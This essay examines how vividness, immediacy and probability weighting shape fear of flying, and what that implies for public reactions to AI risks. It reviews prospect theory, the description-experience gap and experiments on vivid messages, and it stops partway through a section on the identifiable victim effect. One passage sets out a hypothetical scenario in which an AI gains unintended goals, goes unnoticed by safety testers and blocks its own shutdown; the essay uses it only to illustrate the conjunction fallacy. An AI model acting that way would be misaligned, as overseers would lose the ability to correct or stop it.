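# Vividness, Immediacy and the Fear of Flying: How People React to AI Risk and How It Can Be Communicated

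## What the fear-of-flying pattern is

Some people know that flying is safer than driving but still drive, because the thought of boarding a plane frightens them. Psychologists and economists who study decisions under risk use such travellers as a stock example. Most of their theories assume that people weigh how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is, but the frightened traveller knows the odds and acts against them. One influential explanation is that the fear people feel while deciding responds strongly to how vivid and how near a danger is, and only weakly to how probable it is.

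The explanation is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), whose possible harms range from car crashes, which officials can count, to human extinction, which has no agreed probability. If people react to these harms as the traveller reacts to planes, public worry is a poor guide to the size of the danger, and telling people the odds may do little to change how much they worry.

### The odds from New York to Chicago

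New York is about 790 miles from Chicago by road and 730 by air. According to USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?*, the 2023 death rate per 100 million passenger-miles (one passenger-mile is one person carried one mile) was 0.53 for people in cars and trucks and 0.003 for air passengers. At these rates, a person has about a 4 in a million chance of dying on the drive and about a 2 in 100 million chance of dying on the flight, which makes the drive roughly 190 times as dangerous.

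Even this comparison understates how safe airlines are, because the air figure includes on-demand air taxis, planes with ten seats or fewer, which accounted for 72% of US air travel deaths between 2003 and 2023. The National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024) reports that over ten years, the death rate per mile in cars and other light vehicles was 595 times higher than on scheduled airlines. According to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, nobody died on a scheduled US airline in 2024, while 300 people died aboard general aviation aircraft, which are mostly private planes.

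Even a bad year changes the death rate from flying less than one might expect. In January 2025, an American Airlines flight and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people (Wisconsin Watch, 2025). The last row of the table compares those 67 deaths with the 773 billion passenger-miles Americans flew in 2023.

| Trip, New York to Chicago | Deaths per 100 million passenger-miles | Chance of dying on the trip |
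|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.53 | 1 in 240,000 |
| Plane, including air taxis | 0.003 | 1 in 46 million |
| Plane, scheduled airlines only | about 0.0009 | 1 in 150 million |
| Plane, in a year with 67 deaths | about 0.009 | 1 in 16 million |

These figures are averages. A sober driver wearing a seat belt runs less than the average driving risk, but that average would have to fall more than a hundredfold to match the plane's. Flyers also have to get to and from airports, and driving twenty miles at each end carries far more risk than the flight itself. Even with those miles included, driving to Chicago is about 18 times as dangerous as going by air.

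### Immediate and anticipated emotions

An immediate emotion is one a person feels while deciding, such as the fear that comes with picturing the cabin door closing. An anticipated emotion is one a person expects to feel once the outcome is known, such as regret at having missed a wedding or relief at having arrived. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, point out that at the moment of choice an anticipated emotion is only a thought about a future feeling. Conventional decision theory can therefore treat the regret as one more consequence, which the traveller can multiply by its probability.

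Immediate emotions are harder to absorb. Rick and Loewenstein call them integral if they arise from thinking about the choice, and incidental if they come from something unrelated, such as a television programme or a bad morning. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) use "anticipatory" for immediate reactions to a risk, such as fear and dread. They want to distinguish these from "anticipated" emotions, though the two words are confusingly similar.

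Three properties of immediate emotions make up the fear-of-flying pattern. The first is that intense emotions can override probability. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because fear responds largely to a mental image of the event, which doesn't show how likely the event is. Someone who imagines winning a lottery pictures much the same scene whether the chance is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000, and the same is true of a plane crash at 1 in 46 million or 1 in 46,000. However, people's feelings do change a great deal when the probability rises from zero to a small chance. They respond only weakly to changes after that, even large ones.

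Immediate emotions are also stronger when the image is more vivid. Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate this with two descriptions from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. In one, Jack sustains fatal injuries in a car accident, and in the other, a truck's trailer rolls onto Jack's car and crushes his skull. Jack dies in both, but readers react more strongly to the second.

The remaining property is immediacy. Fear tends to rise as a danger gets closer in time, even when a person's view of its likelihood and severity stays the same. A traveller may calmly book a June flight in March and become afraid at the gate. So a danger that always seems some years off may never frighten people much, however large they judge it to be.

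### Where the claim comes from

All three properties appear in *Risk as Feelings*, which is mainly a review of other people's research. In its only sentence comparing planes with cars, Loewenstein and colleagues write that ordinary people commonly have powerful fears of outcomes they recognise as highly unlikely, such as plane crashes, while many feel little fear of likelier hazards, such as car accidents. The sentence does not mention people choosing to drive instead of fly.

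Writers often trace the pattern instead to Loewenstein and Lerner (2003), in *The Role of Affect in Decision Making*. This is also a review chapter, not an experiment. It arranges existing findings around a general framework and divides emotions into expected (anticipated) and immediate. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, quote the chapter's strongest sentence, that immediate emotions, as they intensify, "progressively take control of decision making and override rational decision making". They also list driving instead of flying among the harms of overreacting to a risk. But in their own flying example, they suppose that heavy airport security might lead people to drive, which need not involve any fear of planes.

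Popular summaries often credit the example of the frightened flyer to *Emotion* (2010), a chapter Lerner wrote with Dacher Keltner for the *Handbook of Social Psychology*. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) states clearly that a person may feel afraid to fly and drive instead, even though death rates over the same distance are much higher by road. It cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who studied deaths on US roads after September 2001, for those rates, and *Risk as Feelings* for the power of vivid feelings to override sensible choices.

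Researchers assembled the fear-of-flying example from travel statistics and a theory of emotion. It illustrates the pattern well but adds no evidence of its own, so support for the pattern has to come from experiments and from records of what people actually did.

### A wrong estimate or a wrong weight

A frightened traveller may be making either of two mistakes. They may believe that planes crash far more often than they do. Or they may have the probability about right but give the crash too much weight in the decision, or the car accident too little. Formal models of choice distinguish these mistakes by giving each outcome a decision weight that can differ from its probability.

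The familiar explanation of fear of flying is that people overestimate the risk. A teaching post from the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning (2014) presents misplaced fear of flying as a favourite example of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. On this view, crash footage makes crashes seem common, and good statistics should cure the fear.

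Overestimating the danger of flying cannot fully explain why a traveller who already believes the plane is safer would be afraid to fly. On the New York to Chicago figures, a person could overestimate the flight's danger a hundredfold and still correctly rank it below the drive's. The car would start to look safer only at about 190-fold. Below that, a mistaken estimate does not explain why anyone would choose the car out of fear for their life, so something else must explain the crash's influence on that choice.

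Some evidence suggests that fearful people often know the odds. Loewenstein and colleagues quote the anxiety researcher David Barlow, who observed that people with anxiety disorders are typically "well aware that there is little or nothing to fear". Findings from outside aviation also show that the weight people give a risk can change without a change in how likely they think it is. People who have been through a flood or an earthquake, or who know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance, even after researchers account for how likely people think another disaster is. Rick and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which sexual arousal made men less likely to say they would use a condom, but no less likely to agree that withdrawal can still lead to pregnancy. The men were answering hypothetical questions, so this result is only suggestive.

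None of this evidence comes from a survey of what nervous flyers believe about crash rates, and some surely do overestimate them. Feelings can also change people's estimates. In one study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people who had read sad newspaper stories gave higher risk estimates for a range of causes of death. Overestimating a risk and giving it too much weight will often occur together. But the example is interesting because of the travellers who know how small the risk is and still give it too much weight.

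Fearful travellers who avoid flying may not be making a mistake, since a person might reasonably accept an extra 4-in-a-million chance of death to escape several hours of terror. By Loewenstein and colleagues' standard, emotion leads people astray when they act against what they themselves consider the best course. Travellers also would not do better with no fear. Lerner and colleagues introduce the flying example just after describing patients whose brain injuries dull their emotions, and who keep picking risky financial options that they understand to be bad.

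The pattern includes underestimating dangers as well as overestimating them. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that evolution prepared people to fear snakes and heights but not cars or cigarettes, which leave many people unmoved even when they recognise the threat. They suggest that something similar may hold back action on global warming and on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in basements, because even when experts are convinced, precautions may require more fear than the public feels. The comparison with flying therefore leaves open whether people fear AI too much or too little.

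### Which AI harms allow a test

To show that people overreact or underreact to a danger, a researcher needs a known risk to judge the reaction against, a measure of the reaction (such as fear, avoidance, spending or support for a law), and a comparison risk. The comparison shows whether people treat this danger differently from others of similar size or are cautious about everything. Flying has all three, with driving as the comparison.

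Among AI harms, crashes of driverless cars come closest. Operators and regulators can count crashes and miles, researchers can survey how people feel, and human drivers provide an obvious comparison. But deaths are rare. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* puts the US rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, or one per 89 million miles. So a driverless fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death before its operator could say with 95% confidence that it was less deadly than ordinary traffic. Operators can compare rates of injuries and minor collisions much sooner.

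Harm to chatbot users only partly meets the conditions. Researchers can measure how the public reacts to, for instance, a suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot. The size of the risk is much less certain. It depends on how many vulnerable people use these systems, which the companies know better than anyone else, and on how many would have come to harm anyway. Researchers can't work out either number by counting tragic cases.

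Deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, audio or video, raise a different problem because it is unclear what to count. Money lost to voice-cloning scams is fairly easy to record and can be compared with losses from ordinary fraud. A false belief about a candidate is much harder to record, and the most successful fakes go undetected. Researchers can therefore test the fear-of-flying pattern for some deepfake harms, but not for deepfakes as a whole.

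Catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, does not meet the first condition. There is no record of past events from which to calculate a rate, and experts disagree widely about its probability. So nobody can show that the public worries too much or too little about it, as the figures above do for flying. Researchers can still test how people respond to the risk, though not how large it is, by giving different groups different stated probabilities and seeing whether their concern changes, or by making a scenario more vivid while holding the probability fixed.

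### What counts as distortion

Because the true probability of catastrophe is unknown, a warning has to be judged against the evidence it presents, not by whether it leaves people closer to the truth. It distorts when it moves the audience's estimates or priorities away from what that evidence supports.

A completely accurate report on the Washington collision could still mislead viewers if it left them believing that flying is more dangerous than driving, because one crash is no evidence for that. An airline campaign that persuaded people that crashes never happen would also mislead them. Vividness is not a fault in itself. A graphic film about car accidents might bring a driver's concern closer to the odds the film reports, and a dry statistic can mislead, for example when an article reports that a risk has doubled but not that it was tiny to begin with.

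The definition works for catastrophe even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a message reports that experts' estimates range from under 1% to over 50%. The message distorts if it leaves readers certain of doom or certain that there is nothing to worry about. Priorities are harder to judge than estimates because they also depend on what people value, and evidence alone rarely shows how far AI should rank above or below climate change or crime. The definition also does not cover one kind of bad message. If a campaigner presents only the alarming half of the evidence and moves people exactly as far as that half supports, the message does not distort in this sense. Its fault is selection, which readers can detect only by looking at what the campaigner left out.

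## Theories of how feeling changes the weight of a small probability

A person who judged dangers by calculation alone would rank them by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $400 has an expected loss of $4. If the chance of a given harm falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the expected loss falls a thousandfold, and the person should give up far less to avoid it. Economists usually allow for people who dislike large losses more than proportionately, but they still use the probability unchanged in the calculation. Psychologists have several explanations of why people depart from this rule, and disagree about whether the departure begins when people estimate the probability, when they react emotionally or when they choose.

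### Judgement and feeling side by side

Conventional theories treat any fear a person feels while deciding as a by-product that doesn't affect the choice. Loewenstein and colleagues instead propose the risk-as-feelings model, in which a person reacts to a danger in two ways at once.

People react to a risk with both a cognitive evaluation and an immediate emotion such as worry or dread. In the evaluation, they judge how probable and severe the outcomes are, including any regret or relief they expect to feel. This depends mainly on probabilities and outcomes, while the emotion also depends on vividness, immediacy, past experience and background mood. The two reactions affect each other, since people who judge a danger to be serious become afraid, and frightened people judge dangers more pessimistically. Both influence behaviour, but when they conflict, people often act on the feeling.

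Fear does not always determine what people do. In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) recalls flying about a week after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. He believed the danger was very low but still spent a miserable night before the flight.

They call two of the model's claims controversial. One is that feelings can arise with almost no thought, as when a sudden noise frightens someone who has not yet worked out what it was. The other is that evaluation affects behaviour partly through feeling. The second claim matters more for AI, because few people encounter AI risk through anything as immediate as a sudden noise. If it is right, a person could accept every step of an argument that AI is dangerous and still do nothing, because the conclusion did not frighten them.

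The two-way influence also means that worry can grow without new evidence. Loewenstein and colleagues use this to explain public panics, in which concern about a problem rises sharply and then collapses, usually without a sudden change in the risk. Heavy media coverage of one or more vivid cases typically sets off the panic.

### Why the odds drop out of the picture

Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that fear responds to a mental image. If so, lowering the chance of a crash from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 should bring a traveller little relief, because it only adds safe landings, which the traveller was not picturing. Reducing the severity of the outcome should help more, because a rough landing that injures nobody looks different from a crash.

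Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, call this habit "imaging the numerator". People picture the cases in which the event happens and lose sight of the total number of cases. In one experiment the paper cites, people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean, and many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to a bowl with 1 in 10. Those who did knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance.

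The same reasoning explains why the step from zero to a small chance matters so much, because that is when people first have something to picture. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study of insect spray in which people would pay considerably more to cut a poisoning risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than to make a cut twice as large, from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000.

### The probability weighting function

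Prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles, gives this pattern a mathematical form. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, multiply the value of each outcome not by its probability p but by a decision weight w(p). For losses, their formula is:

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For a 1% chance, p^0.69 is about 0.0417 and (1 − p)^0.69 is about 0.993. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.69, is about 1.05. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.05 gives a weight of about 0.04, so a 1% chance of a loss influences the choice about as much as a 4% chance should. For a one-in-a-million chance, the denominator is almost exactly 1, and the weight is about 7 in 100,000, or 72 times the probability.

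With an exponent of 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower exponents make the curve flatter in the middle and steeper at the ends, so a strongly emotional outcome would have a lower exponent than a loss of money. The right-hand column below uses 0.5 only as an illustration.

| Probability of the loss | Weight with exponent 0.69 | Weight with exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45% | 35% |
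| 1 in 100 | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.84% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0072% | 0.10% |

Between the last two rows, the probability falls a thousandfold. The weight falls about 116-fold with the higher exponent and about 30-fold with the lower one. So even with the lower exponent, people respond to the odds much more than they would if they reacted only to a mental picture.

The figure of 0.69 is the median for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. They typically treated a 1% chance of losing $400 as about equal to a certain loss of $14, although the expected loss was only $4. But Tversky and Kahneman report a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the smallest they tested was 1%. The one-in-a-million weight is therefore an extrapolation, not a measurement of how much people exaggerate remote catastrophes.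 Tversky and Kahneman also caution that people may weight events differently when nobody can state the odds, as with catastrophic AI risk.

There is some direct evidence that emotion flattens the curve. In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) fitted a related formula to choices about the side effects of medicines and to choices about losing sums of money that each participant had judged equivalent to those side effects. One number in the formula measures how sensitive people are to probability, and another sets the height of the whole curve. For side effects, sensitivity was lower (0.34 against 0.49 for money) and the curve was much higher. At the average values for participants who saw no prices beside the side effects, a 1% chance of a side effect has a weight of about 54%, compared with 15% for a 1% chance of losing the equivalent sum. Both weights are far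 above those in the table, so the exact numbers depend heavily on the formula and the task.

### Rival explanations

A weighting curve describes how far people depart from the odds but doesn't explain why. Emotion is one possible explanation, but Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, suggests that attention may be enough. Someone reading a pie chart may spend about as long on a thin slice as on a thick one, which would pull the weights of all outcomes towards equality.

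The availability heuristic does not depend on emotion either. Sunstein illustrates it with a study in which people read a list of well-known men and women. They thought the list contained more women when the women were more famous, because those names came to mind more easily. If people judge danger the same way, fear should rise after a widely reported accident and fade with the memory of it, just as purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline. The heuristic explains why people misjudge the odds of a crash, but it does not explain why a traveller who knows the odds is still afraid.

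Slovic and colleagues propose an affect heuristic, in which people base their judgements of something on a general sense of whether it is good or bad. By affect they mean a "faint whisper of emotion", much milder than a traveller's terror. If this is right, news about a technology's benefits should change how risky people think it is. In experiments they describe, people who learned that a technology had large benefits rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot might for the same reason underrate AI dangers that have nothing to do with chatbots.

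In earlier research, Slovic and others asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new or controllable they were, and found that the ratings mostly reduced to two dimensions. One is dread, which is higher for hazards that are potentially catastrophic or hard to control. The other is how unknown the hazard seems, which is higher for those that are new or hard to detect. On a map of 81 hazards that Weber reproduces, nuclear weapons fallout scores high on dread and DNA technology scores high on the unknown. On this view, two hazards with the same death rate can provoke very different levels of fear, even if neither has been in the news.

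Sunstein makes a stronger claim about the odds themselves, which he calls probability neglect. He argues that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and think too little about whether it will happen. He asks whether people would pay twice as much to reduce a 1 in 100,000 risk of a gruesome cancer as to reduce a 1 in 200,000 risk. Someone who weighed the expected loss would pay roughly twice as much, while someone who neglects probability would pay about the same for both. Better statistics would do little to help the second person, because their estimate of the odds isn't the problem.

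Sunstein does not claim that people ignore probability entirely, so probability neglect is hard to distinguish from a very flat weighting curve. Suter and colleagues compared the curve with a rule that ignores the odds and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. When the losses were money, the curve was the better fit for 95% of participants and the rule for none. When they were side effects, the rule was the better fit for 31% and the curve for 29%, and neither fitted the rest. So some people seem to ignore probability when an outcome is emotional, but many do not.

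Philips, Pachur and colleagues found in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* that hurrying students did not widen the difference between their emotional and unemotional choices, so emotion does not seem to simply leave people too overloaded to use the numbers.

Psychological distance may explain why fear rises as a danger gets nearer. Weber draws on a theory that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, and concrete thoughts carry more emotion. People think of coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years as a general idea, but a hurricane due tomorrow makes them think of a particular street and house. Some versions of the theory also treat unlikely events as distant. If those versions are right, lowering the odds should make a danger feel more remote and calm people, contrary to what probability neglect implies.

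### How people come to ignore rare dangers

In the experiments behind the weighting function, researchers tell people the odds. Hertwig and Erev (2009) observe in *The description-experience gap in risky choice* that the evidence that rare events have too much influence comes mainly from such studies. People who learn about a risk from their own experience tend to give rare events too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

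Weber gives an example with two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 90% of the cards paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so the average was also $9. When people saw pie charts of the decks, 72% chose the sure $9. When they instead drew cards until they felt they knew the decks, only 24% did. The small chance of getting nothing put people off much more when they saw it in a chart than when they had to discover it by drawing cards.

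One reason people underweight rare events is that small samples often miss them. Someone who draws ten cards from the riskier deck has a 35% chance of never seeing a blank. Another reason is that people give recent outcomes more weight than older ones, and a rare event has usually not happened lately. When it has, the same habit makes them overreact. Weber's general rule is that rare events usually cause less concern than their probability warrants, but cause more just after they occur.

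Her example outside the laboratory is childhood vaccination. Parents may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and some then refuse it. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, and is likely to feel much more relaxed. The doctor's ease happens to support good advice here, but it would be dangerous if the rare event were a catastrophe. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, therefore regard both description and experience as powerful but imperfect ways to learn about risk.

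Weber used the gap between experience and description to explain why climate change alarmed so few people in 2006. Most had not suffered any serious harm that they could connect with it, so experience gave them no reason to worry. Scientists' descriptions were abstract, statistical and mostly about the distant future, so these did not frighten them either. Climate scientists were more worried, partly because some had seen the changes in the Arctic themselves and partly because they were trained to rely on data and models. Weber added that a hurricane or flood would increase public concern only if people believed that global warming had caused it.

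### A two-sided forecast for AI

If people react to AI in the same way, they are likely to overreact to harms that are recent and easy to picture, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Concern is likely to jump after each widely reported case, provided that people blame AI for it, and then fade. People are likely to underreact to harms that have never happened, such as a permanent loss of human control, because nobody has experienced them and people who use AI every day build up thousands of harmless encounters with it.

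Those encounters are weak evidence of safety. If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, ten years would still pass without one about 90% of the time, so a quiet decade would be only slightly less likely than if the danger did not exist. People who go by experience may still find the quiet decade very reassuring.

The forecast is less certain for catastrophe than for everyday harms because the theories disagree about catastrophe. Mass death, loss of control and novelty all put a hazard high on Slovic's map, so an AI catastrophe ought to be among the most frightening hazards. But Slovic and colleagues also describe a numbing effect, which would keep billions of deaths from feeling billions of times worse than one. In their account, people feel the difference between no deaths and one death much more than the difference between 500 and 600.

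How people learn about the danger should matter too. Someone who reads that experts put the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent is learning from description and may give that figure too much weight, while people who know AI only as a helpful tool on their phone may give the possibility hardly any weight. Both reactions could exist in the same population, and an average level of worry would hide the difference.

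### How detail makes an unlikely story convincing

People can picture a harm that has never happened only through a story. This creates a risk of the conjunction error, which is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of the events in it. The combination can't be more probable, because whenever two events both happen, the first one happens. Adding details makes a story less likely, but it also makes the story more believable, because the details supply causes and make the story easier to picture.

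Loewenstein and colleagues describe a closely related mistake. People were willing to pay more for flight insurance covering death from "terrorist acts" than for flight insurance covering death from "all possible causes", which include terrorism. They were pricing a policy rather than estimating a probability, but the more specific description seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

Suppose a scenario about AI has five steps:

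1. A company automates most of its AI research.
2. The resulting system acquires goals that nobody intended.
3. Safety testers fail to notice them.
4. The company gives the system control of important infrastructure.
5. The system uses that control to stop people from shutting it down.

If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the first two happening is 49% and the chance of all five is about 17%. A reader who finds every step likely may feel that the whole story is likely too, even though it isn't. Any long scenario can mislead readers in this way, including well-known ones such as *AI 2027*.

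Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and treat the 17% as the probability of losing control of AI by any route. Multiplying the steps of one story gives only the probability of that story. If there were ten independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%.

### What fear gets right

Emotion also helps people make good decisions. The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that experience attaches good and bad feelings to the images people use in thinking, so that a poor option feels bad before they have worked out what is wrong with it. He and his colleagues tested this with a card game in which two of the four decks paid more per card but lost money overall because of occasional heavy penalties. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex kept returning to those decks and often went bankrupt, although they wanted to win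 and understood the game. Healthy players showed a stress response in their skin just before choosing a risky deck, but the patients did not.

Loewenstein and colleagues accept that feelings can be essential to good decisions, but point out that the result depends on how the researchers arranged the decks. If the frightening decks had been the profitable ones, the patients would have done better than the healthy players. Fear may have cost many workers money in this way, by keeping their retirement savings out of shares. Fear learned from past dangers is useful when the present danger resembles them, so there is little reason to expect it to be accurate about an AI catastrophe with no precedent.

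A different defence is that dread reflects things people value but death counts leave out. Slovic and colleagues note that dread is related to whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fair. If climbing accidents and factory fumes each killed 100 people a year, someone could find the factory worse without misjudging the number of deaths, because the climbers chose their risk and the factory's neighbours never agreed to theirs. Someone might likewise object more to a danger that a few AI companies impose on everyone than to an equal danger from their own driving. Sunstein concedes that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard.

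Lack of consent can justify reacting differently to two dangers that kill the same number of people, but it is much harder to justify reacting the same way to one danger whether its probability is 1% or 99% on those grounds. Consent is equally lacking in both cases, while the expected harm is 99 times greater at 99%.

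## Controlled experiments on feeling, vividness and nearness

### Paying to avoid a shock

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested whether people respond to the difference between a 1% and a 99% chance of something unpleasant. They asked students to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. Other students answered the same question about losing $20.

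| Outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance of the loss or the shock rose 99-fold, students would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the cash, but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. They did not think the shock was terrible, since they would pay only $10 to avoid an almost certain one. But they would pay most of that sum even when the shock almost certainly wouldn't happen.

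Nobody in the shock experiment paid anything or received a shock. In a companion experiment, students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most preferred the cash when both prizes were certain, but most preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this companion experiment with about 7,000 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that retested 28 findings in psychology, and did not find this change in preference. They did not retest the shock experiment.

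McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve emotion. People can multiply $20 by 1% but can't do the same calculation for a shock. They found a similarly weak response to probability for ordinary objects that arouse little feeling. This explanation could also account for Suter and colleagues' results comparing medical side effects with sums of money, at least for the participants who saw no prices beside the side effects. So people seem to respond less to the odds of a shock or a side effect than to the odds of losing money, but emotion may be only part of the reason.

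### Insurance against a known chance of loss

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, ran the flight-insurance experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe. On average, people offered $14.12 for insurance covering terrorism, $10.31 for mechanical failure and $12.03 for any reason. The any-reason policy includes the other two, so it should be worth at least their combined $24.43, but people offered about half that.

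Fear of terrorists can't be the whole explanation. People offered more than twice as much for hospital insurance covering "any disease or accident" as for hospital insurance covering "any reason", although neither phrase is frightening. Johnson and colleagues also did not state the odds, so people may have overestimated the chance of the events that the wording brought to mind, without giving that chance too much weight.

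Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009), in *Exaggerated Risk*, removed that uncertainty by stating the odds. In their first experiment, 60 students at the University of Warwick made hundreds of imaginary choices. Some chose, for example, between paying £20 for insurance and running a 1% chance of losing luggage worth £400. Others chose between a sure loss of £20 and a 1% chance of losing £400, with no mention of insurance or luggage. Conventional theories of choice treat these as the same decision.

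The students gave the same probabilities more weight when choosing insurance than when choosing between gambles. Kusev and colleagues fitted the same kind of two-number weighting curve as Suter and colleagues. Sensitivity to probability was about the same for insurance (0.69) as for gambles with losses (0.72), but the number that sets the curve's height was about twice as large for insurance (1.60 against 0.79). Those averages imply the following decision weights.

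| Stated chance of the loss | Weight in a gamble | Weight when buying insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 50% | 44% | 62% |
| 90% | 79% | 88% |

Students buying insurance against lost luggage gave too much weight to small and medium-sized chances, but they still cared a good deal about the odds, so they did not show probability neglect. When the same 15 buyers returned ninety days later, their choices followed much the same curve. Another 128 students, at the University of Teesside, showed the same pattern when the insurance covered burglary.

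Kusev and colleagues think memory causes the exaggeration. In a further experiment, they had one group of students rate how frequent various mishaps were, then offered other students insurance against them. Every mishap would cost £680, and the screen always stated its probability. Students chose the cautious option 59% of the time for mishaps the first group had rated frequent, but 40% for mishaps rated infrequent and 32% for gambles. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so the word "insurance" alone does not seem to make people cautious.

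Kusev and colleagues then repeated the study in Tokyo, where students had different ideas about which mishaps were common. When Japanese students thought an event was more common than British students did, they also tended to value insurance against it more highly (a correlation of 0.62). The events were the same in both countries, so this is good evidence that people's impressions of an event affect their choices even after they have read the exact odds.

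It is less clear that emotion is responsible. Kusev and colleagues did not measure fear, and people who rated a mishap as frequent also tended to rate it as risky, so the effects of memory and dread are hard to separate. The experiments are also weak evidence about very unlikely dangers, because the smallest chance in any of them was 1%, about 460,000 times the chance of dying on a flight from New York to Chicago.

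### How much vivid messages persuade

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid messages persuade people more than dull ones, as they should if people react to what they can picture. They judged the effect "weak if existent at all". In 1988 they and two colleagues suggested that it might be an illusion. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages did not change their attitudes any more than dull ones did. A campaigner who asks an audience which advertisement is more powerful could easily be misled.

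Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They pooled 43 experiments from 27 articles, with 7,575 participants, that compared a vivid message with a duller one, such as a photograph with a scientific diagram or a personal testimonial with statistics. On average, vividness moved attitudes 0.31 standard deviations towards the message, and intentions 0.39. For attitudes, this means that a typical person who saw the vivid message was more favourable than about 62% of those who saw the dull one, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

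A few unusual experiments account for much of this. In one Dutch comparison of statistics with testimonials, the effect on intentions was 2.22, several times the average. When Blondé and Girandola removed the outliers, the effects fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. They describe their findings as unchanged, but the effects, though still statistically significant, are little more than half their original size.

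Even the smaller figures may be too high. Journals tend to publish striking results, so small experiments that find nothing often go unpublished. When effect was plotted against precision, the small studies Blondé and Girandola reviewed fell mostly on one side of the average, a common sign of this bias. A formal test gave p-values of 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and they concluded that publication bias was unlikely. That conclusion seems too generous, because such tests often miss bias when there are few studies. They also left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without enough data to calculate the effect size, which would tend to raise the average.

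The effect of vividness on attitudes ranged from −0.46 to 1.82, so vivid messages were sometimes less persuasive. In the experiment with the lowest effect, people who heard an editorial in concrete language agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly, who designed the experiment, argued that vivid material had distracted listeners from the argument.

Vividness changed attitudes more when the topic was positive, such as an attractive product, than when it was negative, such as a disease, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use vividness to warn people. The effect was also larger in experiments where people remembered more of the message, although only eight experiments on attitudes and four on intentions measured this. Testimonials influenced intentions more than other kinds of vivid material did, but this comparison also depends on a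 handful of studies.

Choices about how to present a message usually have small and inconsistent effects. Across 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story and how severe a threat to describe, the option that was better on average typically had an advantage equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The advantage varied so much that this option could well do worse in the next study, even under conditions that were supposed to favour it. These figures compare two versions of a message, so both may still be persuasive.

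Most of the vividness experiments also measured whether people agreed with a message or intended to follow it. The traveller's problem is different, because it concerns how much weight people give to a danger whose odds they know. A vivid message could frighten people without persuading them, and in these experiments that would count as a failure.

### The identifiable victim effect

Charities have long believed that people give more to one named person than to thousands of anonymous ones. In 1987, Americans sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas. The usual explanation is vividness, since donors had seen her picture and her parents' distress and could follow the rescue on television.

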